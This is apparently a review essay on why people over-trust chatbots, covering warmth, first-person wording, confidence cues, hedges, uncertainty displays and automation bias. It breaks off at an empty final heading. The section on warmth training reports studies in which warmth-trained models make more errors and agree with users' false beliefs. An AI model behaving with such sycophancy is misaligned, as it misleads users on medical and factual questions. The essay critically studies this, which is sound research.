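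The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. When the system used "I", participants rated its answers about medication as more accurate and thought it less risky to rely on them. Both effects were reversed for answers about careers. The paper's abstract mentions only the context in which "I" increased trust. It is hard to see why the effect would differ in this way between the two topics, so for now it is best to assume that "I" has no general effect.

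*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares how four generations of American adults, 1,530 people in total, respond to the same two cues. According to Google Research's summary, the voice increased perceived human-likeness and accuracy in every generation, and "I" again had no across-the-board effect. The design matches the 2024 experiment so closely that the participants may overlap, in which case the paper is not an independent confirmation.

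In the 2024 experiment, people who saw the system as more human also rated it as more trustworthy, a correlation common in research on human-like chatbots. But the voice raised perceived human-likeness without raising overall trustworthiness, so the correlation may not mean that human-likeness creates trust. It may reflect differences between people, some of whom give high ratings to everything. Or the voice may have changed perceived human-likeness too little to affect trust.

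The effect of a name is harder to assess because studies rarely vary the name alone. Cohn and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had the name Iris and a recorded human voice than when it had neither. In the Lorraine study, the names came with a profile picture and the label "chatbot" or "researcher".

"Human-like" also covers several impressions. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) uses answers from 373 participants to separate human-like appearance, human-like capacities (to feel, communicate, choose and think) and human-like personality, which includes competence, warmth and morality. A profile picture might change only the impression of appearance, while an expression of sympathy suggests a capacity to feel. Culture affects these impressions, so results from American and European users may not hold elsewhere.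 In human-robot interaction research by Spatola and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, belief in spirits in nature was associated with attributing thought to robots among East Asian participants and with attributing emotion to them among Western participants.

### Warm replies and wrong answers

Warmth seems more likely than first-person pronouns to affect trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions between people and LLMs. Warmth and cognitive empathy, roughly the ability to understand another person's point of view, predicted both trust and perceived human-likeness. Competence predicted trust but not perceived human-likeness.

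Earlier work is less clear on whether warmth also changes what people do. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite one study in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. Their own experiment recorded which answers people chose and which web pages they opened.

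The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which transmits deadly diseases but does not eat people.

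Participants saw the chatbot's answer as soon as they opened a question, and they could not move on for ten seconds. Three of its six answers were right and three were wrong, and the selection varied by participant. Participants could message the chatbot, click a button to search Google, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

Each participant used either a neutral or a warm chatbot throughout. To keep the content the same, the researchers generated the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Because praise, emotional language and friendliness always appeared together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral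 one's at 4.78, above the midpoint, so the experiment in effect compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one.

The table gives the effect of the warm style, with other factors held constant. The odds ratios follow from the published coefficients.

| What participants did | Chatbot's answers | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot | Wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
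| Agreed with the chatbot | Right | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot | All | 0.47 | 1.60 | .077 |
| Chose the correct answer | Wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |
| Chose the correct answer | All | 0.18 | 1.20 | .225 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio of 2.05 means warmth about doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer. A participant with a 50% chance of accepting it from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one, and a 20% chance would become 34%. But the standard error of 0.33 gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

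Yazan and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed more with the warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong, but their figures do not show that the effect was limited to wrong answers. The coefficient for right answers is nearly as large, and its *p*-value of .057 only just misses the usual threshold of .05. Warmth more likely makes people readier to agree with the chatbot in general, though this is also uncertain because the test on all answers together, which uses twice as much data, was not significant either.

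Warmth raised agreement with wrong answers but did not significantly lower accuracy on the same questions. Some participants may have switched from one wrong answer to another, since each question had three wrong options and the chatbot recommended only one of them. Across all six questions, any extra agreement with the chatbot's right answers would also have offset accuracy lost to its wrong ones.

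The researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a reasonable way to remove people who clicked through for the payment, but it also removes the most extreme cases of overreliance. Most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who remained may not be typical users.

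Yazan and colleagues believe that warmth subconsciously nudges people towards the chatbot's answer when their sources conflict, partly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Four of those seven counted its cheerfulness against it. But people may fail to mention an influence for many reasons, and the experiment did not vary how much the sources conflicted.

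### Who checked

According to the browser log, 82 participants visited non-AI websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, however, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have consulted another AI instead of a website, but judging by the log, checking was probably mostly a habit participants already had.

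Participants also checked answers mostly without using the chatbot's links to sources, which accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. About 60% never sent the chatbot a message, so most participants read just one reply per question.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether participants messaged the chatbot, consulted another AI or visited a non-AI site. This is only weak evidence that warmth has no effect. For visits to non-AI sites, the coefficient was −0.59 with a standard error of 0.88, which is compatible with anything from a tenth of the odds of a visit to triple the odds. Participants' habits varied so much that an experiment of this size could have detected only a very large effect.

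Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of whether participants visited non-AI sites, and those with more trust were far less likely to visit any. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that people had before the experiment, but they measured it afterwards. By then, participants who had checked may have discovered that the chatbot was wrong on half of the questions, which would lower their trust. The result therefore doesn't show whether trusting people check less or whether people who check come to trust less.

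Participants who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate, possibly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong answer options from misleading search results. Participants who opened more AI sources, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, gave more correct answers, and Yazan and colleagues recommend checking one AI with another. But individual participants were no more accurate on questions for which they opened more AI sources than usual (coefficient 0.00). People who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

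Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt", which Yazan and colleagues call chatbot literacy, did not predict whether people checked, but it did predict their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing more about chatbots may help people judge what they find, even if it does not make them more likely to check.

People's confidence in their own knowledge may also affect whether they check an answer. People who look things up with a search engine tend to become overconfident in their own knowledge, as if they had known the facts all along. Two experiments in *Mind or Machine?* found that using a digital agent, an assistant that people ask for information in conversation, did not raise participants' confidence in their own knowledge and thinking the way using a search engine did. In the second experiment, a humanised agent appeared to lower that confidence, compared with a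 less human-like agent or no help. People seem to remember that the knowledge is not their own when it comes from something like another person.

This is a point in favour of human-like manner, because overconfidence discourages people from looking further. But a person who feels less knowledgeable might either check more or defer more. There is a hint of deference in Yazan and colleagues' data, where participants who were less confident in their final answers had agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants rated their confidence after answering, so it is again unclear whether low confidence led to the agreement or resulted from it.

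### When training for warmth changes the answers

Yazan and colleagues gave their warm and neutral chatbots the same initial answers, but training a model to be warm may change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured this change in five models (two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o). They took real conversations between people and LLMs, rewrote the LLMs' replies in a warmer style while aiming to keep the content the same, and trained each model further on the result. They then put the same questions to the original and warm models, with no users taking part.

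The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four sets. The average increase exceeded 10 points only when the user's message contained something besides the question, such as an expression of sadness (11.9 points).

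The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warmer one may call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. Someone who acted on that reply could lose time in an emergency, even if they weighed the warm tone sensibly.

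Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would probably not notice the increase in errors. Warm replies were shorter on average, but after adjusting for length the increase was still 6.99 points. Warmth, or something closely tied to it in the rewritten replies, is therefore the likely cause.

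The researchers think this happens because models learn from text written by people, who often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting others when they want to seem kind. Warm wording and a reluctance to contradict go together in that text, so training a model to produce more of one may produce more of the other.

In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two of the models a written instruction to be warm, with no further training. Their accuracy also fell, but by less and not as consistently as when models were trained to be warm. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot used a similar instruction, so any replies after the first might have been less accurate than the neutral chatbot's. The five models Ibrahim and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and newer ones may respond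 differently to training or instruction.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when it is false. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by adding a mistaken belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models then made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

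Sycophancy can cause over-trust because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a user's hunches are right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a chatbot that has not heard her hunches is right on 80. If their errors are independent, both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 8. The chatbot therefore agrees with her 56 times, and she is right in 86% of those cases, so she has good reason to feel more confident when it agrees.

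Now she includes her hunch in each question, and the chatbot switches to her view on half of the 44 questions where it would have disagreed. It agrees with her 78 times, and she is right on 54 of those, or 69%. If it always switched, she would be right on 60% of the questions where it agreed, the same as on her own, so its agreement would be no evidence that she was right. A user who still treats its agreement as an independent opinion will over-trust it, even if she knows exactly how accurate its independent answers are.

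Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out questions that both the user and the chatbot get wrong, so they miss cases where the chatbot endorses a user's false belief. The overreliance rate includes these cases. But when an experimenter prepares the chatbot's answers in advance, as Yazan and colleagues did for the first reply, those answers cannot be sycophantic.

Warmth can therefore do harm in two ways, by making users readier to accept an answer and by making the answer more likely to be wrong. These effects multiply. Suppose a neutral chatbot answers 20 of 100 questions wrongly and a user accepts 10 of those wrong answers. If warmth training adds 7 wrong answers and the warm manner raises her acceptance rate from 50% to 67%, she accepts about 18. Either change alone would raise the number to between 13 and 14. The figures come from different models and different questions, so the total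 is only an illustration. The distinction between the two effects matters for design because removing the emojis and compliments from a warmth-trained model's replies might make users more careful but would not correct the additional wrong answers.

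## How fluency, length and speed are taken as signs of accuracy

A chatbot's manner includes how sure it sounds, as well as how warm it is. People judge one another's certainty all the time, and the cues they rely on are useful. A colleague who answers at once in a firm voice is usually surer than one who pauses and begins with "I think", and someone who knows little about a subject usually has little to say about it. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, cite research in which groups made better decisions than individuals only when their members shared how confident they were.

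A cue such as fluency or a confident tone is a sign of accuracy only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a colleague answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and sounds sure on 72 of her right answers and 6 of her wrong ones. She is right in 72 of the 78 cases where she sounds sure (92%), but in only 8 of the 22 where she hesitates (36%). Now suppose a chatbot also answers 80 correctly, but sounds sure on 76 of its right answers and 19 of its wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time whether it sounds sure or not. Someone who interprets its tone as they would the colleague's will believe its confident answers too readily.

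In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which users mistook fluency and length for signs of accuracy.

### Two estimates of the same answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal estimate of how likely an answer is to be right with the estimate of a person who has read only the model's explanation. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

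To produce text, an LLM computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D, scaled them to add up to one, and called the highest the model's confidence. They did this for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, using 350 questions per model, from high school to professional level. They also had a version of GPT-4o answer 336 trivia questions, asked it whether each answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

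The models then wrote an explanation for each answer. In the first experiment, 122 adults in the United States each read the explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model was right. They did not see the model's own estimate.

To score both sets of estimates, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

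Calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The calibration gap is the users' calibration error minus the model's. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, of which 60 are right.

| Estimate by | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.03 |
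| Model | 40% | 50 | 18 | 36% | 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02 |
| User | 90% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 |
| User | 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

The model's calibration error is 0.05 and the user's is 0.24, so the calibration gap is 0.19. This equals the difference between their average confidence (84% for the user, 65% for the model) because every group in this example is overconfident. The two figures could differ if some groups were underconfident.

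A user can be well calibrated and still not know which answers to doubt. If 60% of the answers are right, a user who rates every answer at 60% has a calibration error of zero. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Discrimination is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. If ties count as half, the model in the example scores 0.75 and the user 0.58, which is similar to the study's actual results.

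| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, users | Calibration gap | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .160 | .751 | .589 |
| PaLM2 | .154 | .291 | .137 | .746 | .602 |
| GPT-4o | .141 | .165 | .024 | .781 | .593 |

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users consistently overestimate the accuracy of LLMs. But the calibration gap for GPT-4o was small, partly because the model was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions. The more consistent result is that users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well.

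The choice of questions probably also inflated the users' calibration error. The researchers selected questions so that the models' low-confidence answers were about as common as their high-confidence ones. GPT-4o answered 85% of a set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have been right about ordinary trivia but overconfident in the experiment. The selection affects the model's calibration less, because the model is less confident on harder questions. It doesn't explain the users' poor discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

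### A hundred extra words

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 other participants explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. Each began with a version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind had about nine words and stated only the answer and the level of confidence.

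Participants rated answers with long explanations higher than those with short ones, and rated answers without a reason lowest. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was .54 with long explanations and .57 with none.

The researchers infer that participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a shortcut, which is possible, but the experiment did not measure how closely anyone read. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Someone who knows no physics could study an explanation of colliding carts line by line and still miss the mistake. She might reasonably take a detailed explanation as evidence that the answer is right, since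 a person who could write one would probably know some physics.

Researchers do not yet know why a model writes a confident explanation when its internal probability for the answer is low. One hypothesis is that models learn to do this because developers train them on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Another is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Steyvers and colleagues tested neither hypothesis. They also did not vary fluency separately from length, so their results do not show how much fluency alone makes an answer seem accurate.

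### Fast answers and easy questions

Speed can suggest confidence without words. In seven experiments, Colombatto and Fleming studied how people infer an agent's confidence from its behaviour. The agents were people, robots and computer algorithms, and none of them conversed, but HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* presents the research as being about "smooth-talking AI".

In the first experiment, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, the participants rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both agents' accuracy and response times in the same way using data from real people.

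Participants thought the agent, whether a person or a robot, was more confident when it answered faster and when it was right. They also thought it was more confident on easier choices, but only if it chose correctly. These inferences are reasonable for people, whose own confidence follows a similar pattern. Participants judged the robot the same way, and gave slightly more weight to its speed than to the person's. They rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46, although the two performed identically.

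A difference remained when the agents were invisible and only the label changed (57 for a "computer algorithm", 48 for a person). It was smaller when the agents judged which of two countries had more people (63 and 59), and there was no overall difference when they identified emotions in faces. These results fit both the favourable and unfavourable sides of the machine heuristic.

The seventh experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause such differences. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (59 versus 55). A reputation for accuracy can therefore make the same behaviour look more confident. But a large difference in earlier accuracy changed the ratings by less than four points, so beliefs about accuracy may not explain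 all of the robot's lead in the first experiment.

An observer can also think an agent is both sure and mistaken, so these ratings do not measure reliance. In the fifth experiment, 52 participants made their own choices, saw advice from a person or an algorithm, and could then change their minds. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants deferred more to the algorithm, but the published figures conflict. If the averages are log-odds, the scale the statistical model uses, they imply that participants changed their answers after 87% of disagreements with the algorithm and 61% of those with the person, yet the paper gives an overall rate of 29.5%. Until someone resolves this conflict, the experiment is weak evidence about advice. The Lorraine study is more direct evidence that people defer to a supposed program, and the supposed chatbot's faster replies may have contributed.

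In other situations, users prefer a slow reply. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an AI's answer. Those who waited longer interpreted the pause as thinking and rated the AI more favourably, even when the content was identical, but they did not use it any differently. The two findings are compatible, because a quick choice between two images suggests that the choice was easy, whereas a quick reply to a request for advice may suggest that it was given without thought.

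*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with five reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering. Both took longer on harder problems. But on any given problem, the models wrote more when they got it wrong than when they got it right, whereas people spent less time on their wrong answers. A user who takes a long wait as a sign of care may therefore trust the model more when it is wrong.

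### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

If people take a chatbot's manner as a sign of certainty, an obvious remedy is for it to say when it is uncertain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of trivia answers, found that how often people relied on an answer depended heavily on its opening phrase. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The phrases were not part of real LLM replies, so the figures show how people interpret the wording when they have little else to go on.

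Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in fuller answers. They asked 404 people difficult medical questions with a yes-or-no answer. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine based on an LLM, in one of three versions:

- answers without any hedge
- answers that sometimes included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but…"
- answers that sometimes included an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but…"

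Participants who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves than those who saw none. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the gain in accuracy to less overreliance, though participants still accepted some wrong answers. The researchers also tracked clicks on the linked sources and asked participants what they based their answers on, but they emphasise the effects on confidence, agreement and accuracy rather than on checking.

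Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, none statistically significant. A significant result for first-person hedges and a non-significant one for impersonal hedges do not by themselves show that the two differ. If they do differ, the reason may be that the first person makes it clearer that the system itself is unreliable, whereas "it's not clear" could mean that doctors disagree. Cohn and colleagues found no general effect of "I" in answers without hedges, so any effect of the pronoun here probably comes from showing whose doubt it is.

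Kim and colleagues randomly chose which answers would contain a hedge, so the system hedged on right answers as well as wrong ones. The hedges therefore gave people a general reason for caution but didn't show which answers were wrong. Whether general caution improves accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose hedges lower agreement with wrong answers by 15 percentage points and with right answers by 5, on yes-or-no questions where rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. If half of the system's answers are wrong, people's accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. If only one in ten is wrong, accuracy falls by 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 points, because the hedges cause underreliance on a mostly accurate system.

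### Numbers, coloured words and diagrams

An interface can also show uncertainty outside the text. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) used coloured highlights in a search tool, for example. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three displays with a version that showed no uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of those answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web or open links, and the text of the answers was the same in every condition:

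- A bar showed one uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the model had supplied when asked.
- A diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- Red shading marked individual words, and was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The shaded words made participants agree with the AI more often, although a warning should do the opposite. The bar and the diagram made participants less confident in their own answers but did not increase agreement. The diagram also led to fewer web searches and less use of the links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, which Villavicencio and colleagues think may be because the questions were difficult.

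The diagram's effect shows that a display of uncertainty can narrow attention. Someone who has inspected a chart of arguments for and against a claim may feel that she has checked the claim, even though the same model produced every argument and score. The study did not test this explanation. The displays also differed in appearance and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the study cannot separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of the design.

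The shading may also have reassured people by leaving some errors unmarked. A word's probability measures how predictable the word was, and a model can split its probability between "about" and "roughly" while giving a high probability to a false date. The harmless word is then shaded red and the date is not. A user who assumes unmarked words have been verified will trust the date more than she would have without any shading.

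### Hedges that track errors

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and hedges on 20. A user checks only the hedged answers and catches every error among them. If 8 of the 10 wrong answers are hedged, she finds 8 errors. If the chatbot hedges at random, she can expect to find 2 for the same effort. The same warning on all 100 answers wouldn't help her choose which to check. In Skitka's second experiment, the word "Verify" on every directive had no effect, and general disclaimers on chatbots have the same problem.

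Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much better users could judge a model's answers if its hedges matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings from their second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. For GPT-3.5, users' calibration error was .150 in this subset, compared with .264 for ordinary explanations, and their discrimination rose from .589 to .694. Both measures also improved for the other two models. A further experiment, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

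This is a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. But the improvement did not depend entirely on that choice, since the average results across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 were still better than with ordinary explanations, with a calibration error of .203 and discrimination of .649.

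In the multiple-choice experiments, participants' own answers did not become more accurate even when the wording matched the model's confidence. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but did not know which of the other three options was right. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study only had to choose between yes and no, and could consult other sources. A hedge is therefore most useful to people who can check the answer or have an alternative to it.

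The method also depends on a good estimate of the model's uncertainty. The internal probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study were fairly informative, but asking a chatbot how sure it is can give a poor estimate. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the stated confidence of Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o varied less with the difficulty of the task than people's does. It also changed when they told the model to answer as an expert or a layman. The problem is not limited to these older models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers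 asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after answering. The ratings tracked the models' commitment to their answers more closely than whether the answers were correct.

Even an accurate hedge can lead to underreliance if users take it to mean the answer is wrong. Suppose answers that begin with "I'm not sure" are right 40% of the time, which is better than guessing on a question with four options. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers that began this way only 4% of the time. Users who discard them without checking further would miss many right answers. A statement such as "about 40% of answers like this one are right" might prevent that, provided the figure is accurate and users have another source to check.

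## Why users stop checking: how attention is divided between the answer and the evidence

Skitka's flight simulations showed that people can still make errors when the evidence is available to them. The best-known explanation, from research on cockpits and control rooms, concerns how people divide their attention.

### How a reliable aid draws attention away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency and automation bias to the same process, which runs roughly as follows:

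1. A person can attend closely to only a few things at once.
2. Several tasks compete for that attention. A pilot has to steer, talk to the ground and watch the engines.
3. An aid takes over one of these tasks and is usually right.
4. The person shifts attention from the raw evidence for that task, such as the engine gauges, to the tasks that the aid does not perform.
5. Nothing bad happens, because the aid is usually right, and the other tasks may even go better.
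6. Without any visible penalty, the habit grows stronger and the person looks at the gauges even less.

A failure with noticeable consequences can reverse this process by drawing attention back to the evidence. But a reliable aid rarely fails, and someone who has stopped checking may not notice when it does, so the habit of not checking strengthens much more often than it weakens.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have manual tasks to do alongside the automated one, and their account treats these competing tasks as essential. They also allow that some people are more inclined than others to leave things to a machine.

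*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a cockpit experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied. Only 25% of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same error. The comparison shows that the automated checklist made the error more likely, but it does not show whether the pilots failed to look at the engine instruments or looked at them and still went wrong.

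### Not looking, and looking without taking it in

In a study of older automation, researchers recorded controllers' eye movements during a simulation of air traffic control. Controllers who missed a conflict between two aircraft had looked less often at the radar display, which showed the evidence of the conflict.

In process-control simulations, participants ran a technical system, such as a spacecraft's life support, with an aid that diagnosed faults. They had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers knew which readings each person had checked before accepting a diagnosis. Some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening the readings that would have refuted it, while others opened all the necessary readings and still accepted it.

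That second group may have noticed the contradiction and decided that the aid was more likely to be right, or they may have looked at the numbers without taking them in. A record of clicks can't show which happened. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message provide a clue, because some of them later remembered other signs of fire that the simulation had never shown. If they had noticed normal readings and consciously overruled them, they would presumably remember them as normal. It seems more likely that they saw what they expected to see, though they may also have filled in the missing signs afterwards to justify shutting down the engine.

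Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish two types of automation bias. In the weak type, which they associate with negligence, users follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong type, which they associate with deference to the machine's authority, users know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Someone who reads a gauge without taking it in doesn't fit either type very well, because she has consulted the evidence but doesn't realize that it contradicts the machine.

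### When skipping a check makes sense

Failing to consult the evidence is not always negligent, since a skipped check is a mistake only if the check was worth its cost. As a rule:

Check if error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would give a chatbot user 60 minutes of extra work, and a check would catch 60% of errors. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, a check saves her 0.05 × 0.60 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on average, so she should spend no more than that on it. If 20% are wrong, she can justify spending up to 7.2 minutes.

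Now suppose the check takes 3 minutes, which makes it worthwhile if the error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.60 × 60), or about 8%. A user who believes the error rate is 5% will skip the check, which would be sensible if she were right. If the rate is actually 20%, she loses an average of 4.2 minutes per answer by skipping it. She reasoned correctly from a wrong estimate, so she neglected the check because she trusted the answers too much, not because she was careless. Telling her the true error rate would help her more than telling her to be careful.

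She may keep her false estimate of the error rate for a long time, because people who do not check seldom find out how often they were wrong. Suppose only one in ten wrong answers comes to light without a check. If 20% of answers are wrong, she will notice a problem in only 2% of all answers, and a check will seem worth only about 43 seconds of her time. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe this lack of a penalty for not checking, but here it affects her beliefs about the chatbot rather than her habits of attention.

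Some users may have good reason to skip a check even when they know the chatbot is often wrong. If the error rate is 20%, a beginner who would catch only 10% of the errors saves an average of 1.2 minutes by checking, which is less than the 3 minutes the check takes. Better evidence, or someone who can interpret it, would help her more than a reminder to check. This calculation also counts only the losses that the user takes into account. If she passes the answer on to a client who will bear the loss, skipping the check may be wrong even if it is in her own interest.

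To test whether people are following such a rule or a habit, researchers can change the stakes or the effort that checking takes. People who weigh the effort against the benefit will then change how often they check, whereas people acting out of habit should carry on as before. Skitka's students did not over-trust their aid. They lost little by making a mistake in a simulator, and each glance at a gauge took their attention away from the joystick, so their neglect of the gauges may have been more sensible than it looks. The same may be true of participants in many laboratory studies.

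### How checking a chatbot differs

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) describes two ways that everyday chatbot use differs from the use of decision aids in older studies. People in those studies accepted or overrode a single recommendation, while a chatbot user rephrases questions and combines parts of several replies. They also often had no way to check the recommendation independently when they had to decide, whereas a chatbot user can quickly look up a fact, generate the reply again or ask the chatbot to explain itself.

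The second difference does not apply to all the older research, since Skitka's students could check the aid with a glance. A chatbot user often has to leave the conversation to find independent evidence, which takes more effort than a glance but less than many professional checks. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-workers suggested that beliefs about a computer's authority matter most when all the relevant information is easy to see, and that vigilance and effort matter more when it is harder to obtain. If so, the effort of finding evidence may influence chatbot users more than it influenced people in a simulator.

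Some ways of checking a chatbot's answer are also better than others. A user who asks the chatbot to explain its reasoning is consulting the same source again, and may get a more detailed version of the same error. Some of the high-trust participants in Yazan and colleagues' study used the chatbot to check its own answers.

People who ask a chatbot a question may have no other task competing for their attention. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily protect them from automation bias. They cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found the bias even when people had only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram or looking for cancer in a scan. Competition between tasks therefore can't be the only cause.

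The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure has an effect similar to that of a competing task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some research in which people relied on automation more when time was short and other research in which they relied on it less. We therefore cannot safely assume that a hurried chatbot user checks less than one with plenty of time.

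### Confirming a misreading of one's own words

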